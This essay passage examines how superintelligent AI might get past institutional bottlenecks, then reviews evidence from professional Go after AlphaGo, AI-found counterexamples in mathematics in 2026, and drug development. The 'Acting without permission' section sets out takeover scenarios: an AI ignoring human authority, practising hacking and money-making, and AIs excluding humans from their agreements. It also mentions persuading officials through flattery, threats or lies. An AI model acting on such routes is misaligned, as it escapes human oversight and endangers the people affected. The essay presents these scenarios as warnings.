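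To support the last objection, Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against that opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

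Thorstad is more persuasive about how often fast growth stops. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but there are now a little over eight billion. His objections count heavily against growth by many orders of magnitude within months, but less against AI that makes research ten times faster. His own example of a bottleneck allows that speedup, which would still put great pressure on institutions.

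### Persuading the people in charge

A superintelligence might not have to wait for institutions to improve. It could persuade the people who run them, help the competitors that adopt it win, or act without permission.

Persuasion can work only if an acceptable deal exists. Suppose new water pipes are worth $100 million to a city's residents and cost $60 million, while water workers and tanker owners would lose $20 million. If the residents pay the losers $25 million, everyone gains. A brilliant negotiator might find such a deal that a mayor had missed. But if the city pays over ten years, the workers have to believe that the next mayor will keep the promise. Hanson argues that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions that enforce such agreements. A city where armed gangs sell the water probably has weak institutions.

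This route also depends on people listening and on the other side having no equally good adviser. If the tanker owners have a superintelligence too, it may find them a better deal or a better way to delay. Flattery, threats or lies can persuade people without a fair deal, but then the city might get pipes it doesn't need.

### Rewarding whoever adopts first

Competition can make an institution change even if the people in it aren't persuaded that it should. Yudkowsky argues in his reply to Chollet that smart people get around bottlenecks often enough to have kept the world economy growing. If one firm lets AI make decisions in an hour and its rival needs a month of meetings, the rival may have to do the same or close.

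In the debate with Hanson, Carl Shulman described an extreme case, an economy of software workers copied from human brains. A slightly more productive copy could outbid the others for computers and take over most of the market. This requires that customers can switch, that someone can copy the better worker cheaply and that the losers accept their loss. Shulman doubted that the losers would accept it, because they would face deletion and might use politics or violence to survive.

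Being first with better tools doesn't always lead to success, either. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, saw in the 1960s that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated video conferencing and linked text in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks that a new tool needs thousands of small improvements from a large community before it gives anyone much of an advantage. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

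Competition is likely to work best where customers can easily leave, as in software. A city usually has only one water system, and a drug company that dislikes its regulator can't choose another in the same country. Countries compete, but a family that drinks unsafe water gains little from better pipes abroad. Competition also hurts a careful company when a reckless one gets ahead.

### Acting without permission

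People can sometimes get around an institution legally. If AI designed a cheap household device that made any water safe, families could buy one without the finance minister's approval. This works only if a technical substitute exists and no rule forbids it.

In the more drastic version, an AI ignores human authority. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could design its own proteins, and from them its own molecular machinery, would still depend on the human economy. This assumes that the AI can turn designs into working machines without human suppliers, and that nobody stops it in time. "Limits to Learning" objects that such an AI would have no experience of taking over the world and would have to learn from failures that people would notice. That is a good reason to doubt a flawless first attempt, but it is less reassuring if the AI can practice the parts separately, such as breaking into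 computers or earning money. Thorstad accepts that AI might acquire such abilities, but thinks nobody has shown that they would be enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Hanson suggested that AIs would respect human institutions because they would rely on the same institutions to keep peace with one another. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to leave humans out of those institutions, since humans would be slow, defenseless and of no use to them. History partly supports both views, since rival states have often kept treaties with each other while taking land from people too weak to resist.

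Most people who make this argument regard it as a warning. When he was young, Yudkowsky wanted to create superintelligence as quickly as possible, but he came to see it as a grave danger. A machine that could lay pipes against a city's will could also do things to the city that nobody wanted. The rules that delay useful drugs also keep poisons off the market, and an AI able to evade those rules would escape the protection as well as the delay. Hanson would have developers show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for harm their AIs might cause. Development would then slow where insurers saw a risk. Hanson reads Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all badly underestimate the danger.

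## Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have already faced an intelligence far stronger than their own, although only at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. AlphaGo's arrival is one of the few cases in history in which human brains stayed the same and more intelligence came from outside. Go players have kept records of their games for centuries, so researchers can compare how people played before and after AlphaGo.

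In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The first seven moves can be played in more than 94 quadrillion ways, so nobody can calculate the best opening, and players have relied on tradition. They usually start near the corners, where they follow standard sequences, called joseki, that leave both sides about even.

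Authority helped shape this tradition. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a move that was gaining popularity around 1990 and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, judged it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. He may have been right, but other players had little evidence for his judgment besides his reputation.

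Computers then became much better judges than any human. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no person has passed 3,900. That gap implies odds of more than 1,600 to 1 against the best human in a game.

### The same players, better moves

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, simulated 10,000 game patterns for each move. The study compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A smaller difference means a higher quality score.

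The quality of opening play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The long plateau is surprising because professional Go grew enormously in that time, and players gained international tournaments, online play and searchable databases. These changes apparently did little to improve the opening. But the statistical model could hide some progress. It gives each player a separate baseline, so if every generation started out stronger than the last, the baselines would rise while the yearly trend stayed flat. The later rise is stronger evidence of improvement because it means that the same people began to play better.

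Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their data. They subtracted the number of that move from 60 to get a novelty score, so a game that first departs from earlier games on move 10 scores 50, and later departures score lower. The score tends to fall over the years as known sequences accumulate, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

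New moves also became better. The table shows average quality according to their model, relative to ordinary moves before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Departing from known sequences of moves used to weaken a player's game, but after AlphaGo it had almost no such effect. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play partly by encouraging novelty, but their data imply that the direct effect was small. A game has one first new move, which improved by 1.11 points, and up to 59 others, which improved by 0.60 each. The new move therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the total gain.

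Professionals seem to have learned some judgment from the program as well as memorizing sequences. About 40 percent of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games no longer resemble any earlier game. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. However, KataGo both helped train the players and rated their moves, so a player who learned to favor the same kinds of moves would score well even where another move was just as good.

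Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured the improvement in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, using games from 2015 to 2019, before and after the first public release of a superhuman program, Leela, in February 2017. Before the release, the average professional move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterward, the loss was about 0.76 points smaller. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game lowered their chance of winning by 4 to 7 points less than before. Young professionals improved more than older ones, who had more to unlearn.

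TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who practices with AI, disagrees with Shin and colleagues, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that their data show a minimal effect on human performance. "Minimal" seems to understate a 30 percent reduction in the gap within three years, but about 70 percent of the gap remained even though players could consult a nearly unbeatable AI every day.

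### Four centuries of openings

The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mostly by tracking the first two moves, which strongly influence what comes next. To measure variety, he used the effective number of openings,

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is each opening's share of games. If players use two openings equally often, *D* is 2. If they use one of them 90 percent of the time, *D* is about 1.4. Of the 16,902 possible pairs of first moves, only 256 appear in the records, and the eight most common account for 90 percent of games. Over the whole period, *D* is 11.1.

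The biggest burst of new openings came in the early twentieth century, when young professionals such as Go Seigen tried radical ideas. Most of these openings disappeared after the Second World War. Variety recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, then declined to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, so AI didn't start the decline. Variety rose moderately when AI arrived, and the mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018. Within a few years, though, the mix was changing no faster than before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared.

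This partly reflects how good human players already were. Modern programs and people largely agree on the traditional first moves, though the self-taught AlphaGo Zero could have shown that they were wrong. Beheim points out that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary in 1916, but not in 2016, by which time players had found much of it themselves.

Beheim also reports that openings were most varied when the number of players was moderate. Variety peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many professionals as now, organized into many small communities instead of a few very large ones. This fits the idea, also raised in the debate about population size and toolmaking, that partly separate groups keep more approaches alive. But his chart leaves out one extreme period in the early twentieth century, when only 197 players used the equivalent of 25.7 openings. The number of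 players also grew alongside the internet and knowledge of the game, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Less variety isn't necessarily bad, because players should abandon openings that lose.

### New corner patterns, and fewer of them

The first two moves may be too coarse a measure to show most of what AI changed. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight moves in a corner, using a database of 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games between 2003 and 2021. The patterns dominant before 2017 quickly became obsolete. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before, but soon made up 18.7 percent of all corner patterns. A joseki is supposed to be fair to both sides, and the new favorites were fairer than the old ones.

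The range of patterns narrowed at the same time. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns of each year had together made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. Their share rose to 37 percent. Choi and colleagues also added up the squares of all the patterns' shares, which gives a standard measure of concentration:

*H* = Σ *s*²

If players used *n* corner patterns equally often, *H* would be 1/*n*. *H* rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally used patterns to 20. This is stronger evidence of narrowing than the study of AI papers in science, because it follows a single field before and after its members started using AI.

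The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players can make better use of the program because it doesn't explain its moves. Anyone can copy the first eight moves, but a player also has to know what to do when the opponent answers differently. Top players also had no better human to learn from.

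Games can become more novel and less varied at the same time. If every professional replaced an old corner pattern with the same new one in the same year, their games would be new compared with past games but more alike. Whole games can still differ when their parts are standard, because even 20 patterns in each of four corners allow 160,000 combinations, more than the number of games in Beheim's sample.

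The three studies describe the same change at different levels of detail. AI left the traditional first moves mostly in place, overturned many of the standard sequences that followed, and briefly made players much more willing to experiment. A new consensus soon formed around the program's choices. Players may have been as conformist as before, but after 2017 they were copying the program, so the conformity that had kept some mediocre patterns in use now spread better ones.

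### Positions that are harder to handle

AI may also have changed the middle of the game, where players can no longer rely on memorized patterns. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when fights in different parts of the board depend on each other, so that a player can't settle one without affecting several others.

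To measure it, they had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point. They then added a stone at random places and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. Those that changed together got a stronger link, especially if they were close to each other. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how strongly a disturbance can spread. For example, six groups have a tension of *w* if they form three separate pairs, each with a link of strength *w*, and 5*w* if all six are linked to each other at that strength.

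Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Professionals now play positions almost as entangled as those of Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Beginners produce more tension than masters because their fights are uncoordinated, and random moves produce even more, so high tension alone isn't a sign of skill. But modern professionals' games resemble those of strong programs more than those of beginners.

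The paper's title attributes more of the change to AI than the dates support. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise after 2008 with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals were much stronger than those programs and had little reason to imitate them, so something else probably started the trend. The jump after 2016 is easier to attribute to AI. The researchers also found that humans make more errors as fights accumulate, while strong programs make few errors throughout, so people have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they have learned to play them well.

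Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, seems to have had this problem in July 2026, when he played three games against KataGo. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Korean reporting, says he blamed his loss in the first game on copying the AI's style, which led to fierce fighting. He returned to his own style and won the next two. He had a two-stone handicap in his favor, so the victory is less dramatic than the title of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* suggests. Still, the best move for a program may be a poor choice for a person who can't calculate what follows.

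### Art, answer keys and a new teacher

Players disagree about whether the change has been good for Go. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reprints Michelle Kim's interviews for MIT Technology Review. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, said he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art. In 2021, the Chinese champion Ke Jie complained that seeing the same openings repeatedly was tiring and painful.

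Shin Jin-seo is more enthusiastic. He spends most of his waking hours before a match studying KataGo's suggestions and trying to work out the reasons for them. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, said she had to abandon everything she had learned because her intuition "turned out to be wrong." She is now trying to develop a new intuition from the program's moves, which she doesn't fully understand. According to Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, top players still haven't worked out the general principles behind those moves. They know better moves than their teachers did, but they resemble the Tukanoan cooks, who could prepare manioc safely without knowing the chemistry.

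Women may have gained the most from training with AI. Professionals used to train with top male players, in circles that women found hard to enter. KataGo gave women another way to get excellent training. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young said that analyzing men's games with AI also broke a psychological barrier, because she could see how often they made mistakes. A few prominent successes can't establish how much of this was due to AI, but it plausibly helped women get around a social obstacle without removing it.

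### Why Go could change so quickly

Go players could act on what AI taught them almost immediately. A professional could try a new corner pattern without a grant, peer review, a permit or a change in government policy. The rules were fixed, and a player whose experiment failed lost only one game. Rivals who kept using inferior patterns were at a disadvantage, so they had a strong reason to switch.

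Each game also ends within hours or days with a clear winner, but the winner may have played a bad opening, so one result is weak evidence about any single move. If a move lowers the chance of winning from 50 to about 47.5 percent, a player would need roughly 1,600 games to detect the difference reliably from results alone (two standard errors, or 1/√*n*, must be no larger than 0.0247). This helps explain why intelligent, competitive people kept using inferior patterns for so long, and why a famous player's opinion had so much influence. Few other fields have a test as quick and trustworthy as KataGo, which evaluates a position in seconds and lets a doubter play out the position against it.

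Go makes AI look less useful than it might be elsewhere, though, because professionals can train with a program but have to choose their own moves in tournaments. The program's intelligence helps them only as far as they can absorb it, which is why the 2021 study found that their gap with KataGo had shrunk by 30 percent but not closed. Tournaments have good reason to keep this rule, since fans prefer to watch people, but someone who needs a theorem proved usually cares less about who proves it.

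## AI proofs in mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians need even less permission to act on an idea than Go players do. A proof can be right without anyone paying for a laboratory, recruiting patients for a trial or digging up a street. If conformity, rules and physical work hold back other fields, mathematics shows what AI can do when rules and physical work are almost absent.

DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that science would still have limits if machines did all the thinking better and more cheaply than people. Four things would remain scarce: good choices of question, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. Pure mathematics and parts of computer science don't need access to the physical world, because the problem,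 the attempted solutions and the decisive check all fit inside a computer. For these fields, *p* in the bottleneck formula is close to 1.

DeBardeleben's example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A public table tracks the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. Its log lists 192 new records between January and October 7, 2026, across 80 of the 126 combinations. The log is incomplete for earlier years and doesn't show that AI caused the increase, but hardly any laboratory science could progress that fast.

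DeBardeleben accepts the objection that capable AI would also make it easier to choose questions and check answers, since both are mostly reasoning, but argues, much as Kelly does, that reasoning can't replace a missing measurement. This rarely limits mathematicians, because they seldom need measurements.

### What a proof checker does

Checking results used to be slow even in mathematics. An expert may need weeks to read a long proof, so experts decide what to read partly by who wrote it, but reputation is an unreliable guide. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed a proof of the Jacobian conjecture that contained subtle errors.

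A formal proof checker such as Lean makes reputation unnecessary. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. A human reader will accept the following at a glance:

*a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*)

In Lean, the author has to define "even" as 2 times a whole number, then justify each equals sign with a rule already in the system. A small core program checks every step, however obvious it seems and whoever wrote it, and rejects the proof if one is missing. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, proved one of Paul Erdős's open problems this year with the help of a language model. With a checker, someone like Price can have a proof verified without first persuading a professor to take it seriously.

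The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone defined "even" incorrectly, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four nearest neighbors and each pair is shared by two points.

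Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs in many directions. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a typical point in a grid has 16 other points at distance √65. If one shrinks the grid until √65 becomes 1, there are about 8*n* pairs. Larger numbers work better still, and with the best choice the number of pairs grows like

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The exponent sinks toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

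In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements that do, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains that doubling the number of points then gives about 2.02 times as many pairs instead of 2, or about one percent more. If Erdős had been right, that extra percentage would have shrunk toward zero as the number of points grew.

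Most specialists believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture was true. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine outside mathematicians gave a shorter version of the proof and added their reflections. One of them, Timothy Gowers, had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. People then checked the proof in the ordinary way. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Arul Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample instead of a proof.

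The model extended Erdős's idea. One can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with number systems of higher and higher dimension and projected the resulting grids onto the plane. The theory this required was decades old, but it came from algebraic number theory, which few people working on the problem knew well.

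Sawin explains why someone could have come close and given up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one other number system and let the grid grow. Every choice of system gives exactly Erdős's result, so there is no sign that the choice matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in this area. He thought of letting the dimension grow, but considered it a "very scary" approach that often fails.

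Thomas Bloom, who writes about Erdős's problems, lists four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to succeed: spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right theory. If one in ten candidates met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Only the second condition is directly about conformity. The third is partly about courage, and the fourth is about specialization.

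Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much work as they spent on the AI's proof. But without that proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. This is speculation by people who already knew the answer, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look easier than they were.

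### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point in space and computes new coordinates for it by adding and multiplying the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small volumes around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map doesn't fold or crush the space nearby. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in its general form in 1939. It held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can send every point back to where it started.

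On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the World Cup final. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

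Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, which no map can do. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and, as a simple consequence, in all higher ones. It remains open in two dimensions.

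Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand. By July 20, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also verified it in the proof checker Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and others had verified it in Lean, another proof checker.

The consensus was much weaker for the Jacobian conjecture than for unit distances. Harvard Mathematics Department's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book that described the conjecture as widely believed in two dimensions but suspected false in higher ones. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the state of opinion before the discovery, two days after Alpöge had posted a counterexample. Claude replied that mathematicians were divided and, wrongly, that nobody had found a counterexample. It repeated what people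 had written before July, but a Claude model had found the counterexample when someone set it to work on the problem.

A user's suggestions can steer an AI's search. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT disproved that conjecture after its user mentioned that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample might exist. This was a strong hint, because mathematicians already knew that the Gaussian conjecture implied the Jacobian one, so if the Jacobian conjecture was false, the Gaussian one had to be false too. It is therefore too simple to call AI "free from the confirmation biases" of research communities, as Jeannot (2026) does in *The Industrialization of Research*.

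The hard part was finding the counterexample. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the polynomials in Alpöge's map have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. About 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients have to vanish, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

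Tao then explains why the map works, using an idea that needs only school algebra. The polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root one assigns to the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same product, even after one fixes the scale of the factors. But if one starts from one of these pairs and changes the product slightly, its roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. One can therefore undo the multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The last step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this setup that polynomials can turn into ordinary space. Such a slice exists, but Tao doesn't have a fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

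Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he reaches essentially the same map with very elementary mathematics. He sets one coordinate equal to *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* and makes the simplest choice at every later step, until one unknown remains:

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0

The only solution is λ = −2/3, which gives a counterexample. The whole derivation takes a few pages. But van den Essen chose his starting point after a former student remarked on the corresponding part of the AI's map, and he would hardly have kept making simple choices without knowing that they could lead to a counterexample. Experts had had the necessary techniques for decades, but no reason to expect that this path, out of a huge number, would work.

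### Matrix multiplication and fluid flow

Computers constantly multiply matrices (tables of numbers), including when they run AI. The school method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to large matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

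AI has improved on Strassen's trick in one small case. Using the trick twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. DeBardeleben describes how it found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that needs only 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Using the new method repeatedly on large matrices gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79, which is well above the 2.37 that people had already reached by other means.

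Conformity explains little of the 56-year wait. People believed the exponent was 2, which encouraged them to look for faster methods, and anyone can check a new method by multiplying out its formulas. But the entries can be combined in a huge number of ways, and a program that tests each attempt automatically can search far more of them than a person can.

Another result that DeBardeleben mentions also suggests that some of these problems required great effort. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time.

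### How belief affects the search

Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could complete it in time *t* after receiving a hint of *k* bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is worth one bit to someone who thinks a proof and a counterexample are equally likely, but Gowers argues that it is worth more to someone who believes the conjecture. If an expert thinks the conjecture has a 5 percent chance of being false, the hint is worth log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, by the standard measure in information theory. The first part of the formula is then ten times larger than for someone with no opinion.

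A mistaken belief can also last because it discourages people from looking for counterexamples. Bloom suspects that Erdős grew more confident as decades passed and nobody improved on his grid. But a failure to find a counterexample is good evidence only if people have looked for one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a counterexample exists. If a serious search would find it 80 percent of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 17 percent. If people hardly look and would find it only 10 percent of the time, their failure lowers the chance only to 47 percent.

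Litt thinks such problems stay open either because people fix on a wrong belief or approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. He thinks this should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because it suggests that specialization has kept them from finding good results. In the study of elite life scientists, outsiders similarly brought useful ideas into a subfield after its star died. OpenAI's model already had knowledge of both fields it needed, so it didn't depend on outsiders entering a field after a leading researcher's death.

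This explanation does not fit most open problems. When Gowers first heard that AI had settled the unit distance problem, he thought it had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he thought might take less insight. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could call easier than expected. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, which took thousands of agents, fits that prediction.

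OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of what share of open problems AI can solve. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9 percent, using the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. The solved problems may still have been hard for people, and the model failed to solve the rest even though it was very capable and had no career concerns.

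### Credit and understanding

Mathematicians have criticized how OpenAI presents its results. Wood notes that the AI's paper on unit distances left out closely related earlier work. A human author could claim not to have known about that work, but a model trained on the literature is in some sense familiar with it. She adds that the public hears about the successes but not all the false proofs, and that it may be easier for AI to convince people than to be right. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, asks whether the mathematicians whose papers the model probably used meant to supply a company with headline results.

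It is also unclear who should get the credit. The original paper lists OpenAI as its only author, but one person ran the model and two others verified the proof (Computational Complexity, 2026). Alpöge called Fable his "close friend," while Cook compares it to a piece of chalk.

After the unit distance result, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, they ask researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. They also warn against announcing claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels. Alpöge announced his result on social media, but peer review could have added little to a formula that thousands of people could check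 the same evening. The warning makes more sense for long, unformalized manuscripts, such as some of the 722, which may still contain errors.

Even a correct result may teach people little. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that the counterexample showed the "how" without the "why." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia compared it to a tablet from Moses saying that cancer can be cured, with no explanation of how. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) propose that science record such results as verified but not yet understood. They argue that a community that can't explain its knowledge can't notice when that knowledge fails. This argument is stronger in medicine than in mathematics, where a proved theorem won't fail. But mathematicians also need explanations, which give them new ideas.

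Explanations of the Jacobian counterexample came quickly. One day later, Andy Jiang posted a geometric account, which *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) says he also found with AI. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists an infinite family of counterexamples from July 20 and another geometric explanation from July 23. AI may therefore help people understand the results it produces.

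But this was a famous problem with a one-line answer, and leading mathematicians dropped other work to study it. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts won't get that much attention. A mathematician who spent a week on each of the 722 would need almost 14 years, and Lean can shorten only the time spent checking. Readers will have to choose, and many will probably start with problems they have already heard of.

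## Developing medicines

A mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it, but a new medicine has to pass tests in cells, animals and people, and a regulator has to approve it before a company can sell it. Medicine therefore faces all the limits that mathematics mostly avoids. AI developers have also made some of their largest promises about medicine.

### From target to approval

Drug projects usually begin with a target, such as a protein that researchers think helps cause a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target and choose the best one as the candidate. Researchers then test the candidate for toxic effects in cells and animals. In Phase 1 trials, doctors typically give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In Phase 2 they look for signs that it helps patients, and in Phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in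 hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

Finding a drug candidate usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug discovery company. Clinical development takes much longer, with a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Some of that time passes between trials, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months. Aitken (2024) estimates that it takes 11 to 16 years to get from the first patent filing or first human test to launch.

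Only about 10 percent of drug candidates that enter Phase 1 trials are approved. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the cost of a new drug at more than $1 billion to $2 billion, with about three quarters of that spent on drugs that fail. Other estimates range from $318 million to $2.8 billion. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950.

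Many of these failures begin with a wrong guess about biology. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) note in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that a wrong choice of target often becomes apparent only in Phase 2, years later. Animal studies are also poor predictors of results in humans. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, and only 20 percent led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes in humans could be classified, three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the condition the rodents had.

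### Amodei's forecast

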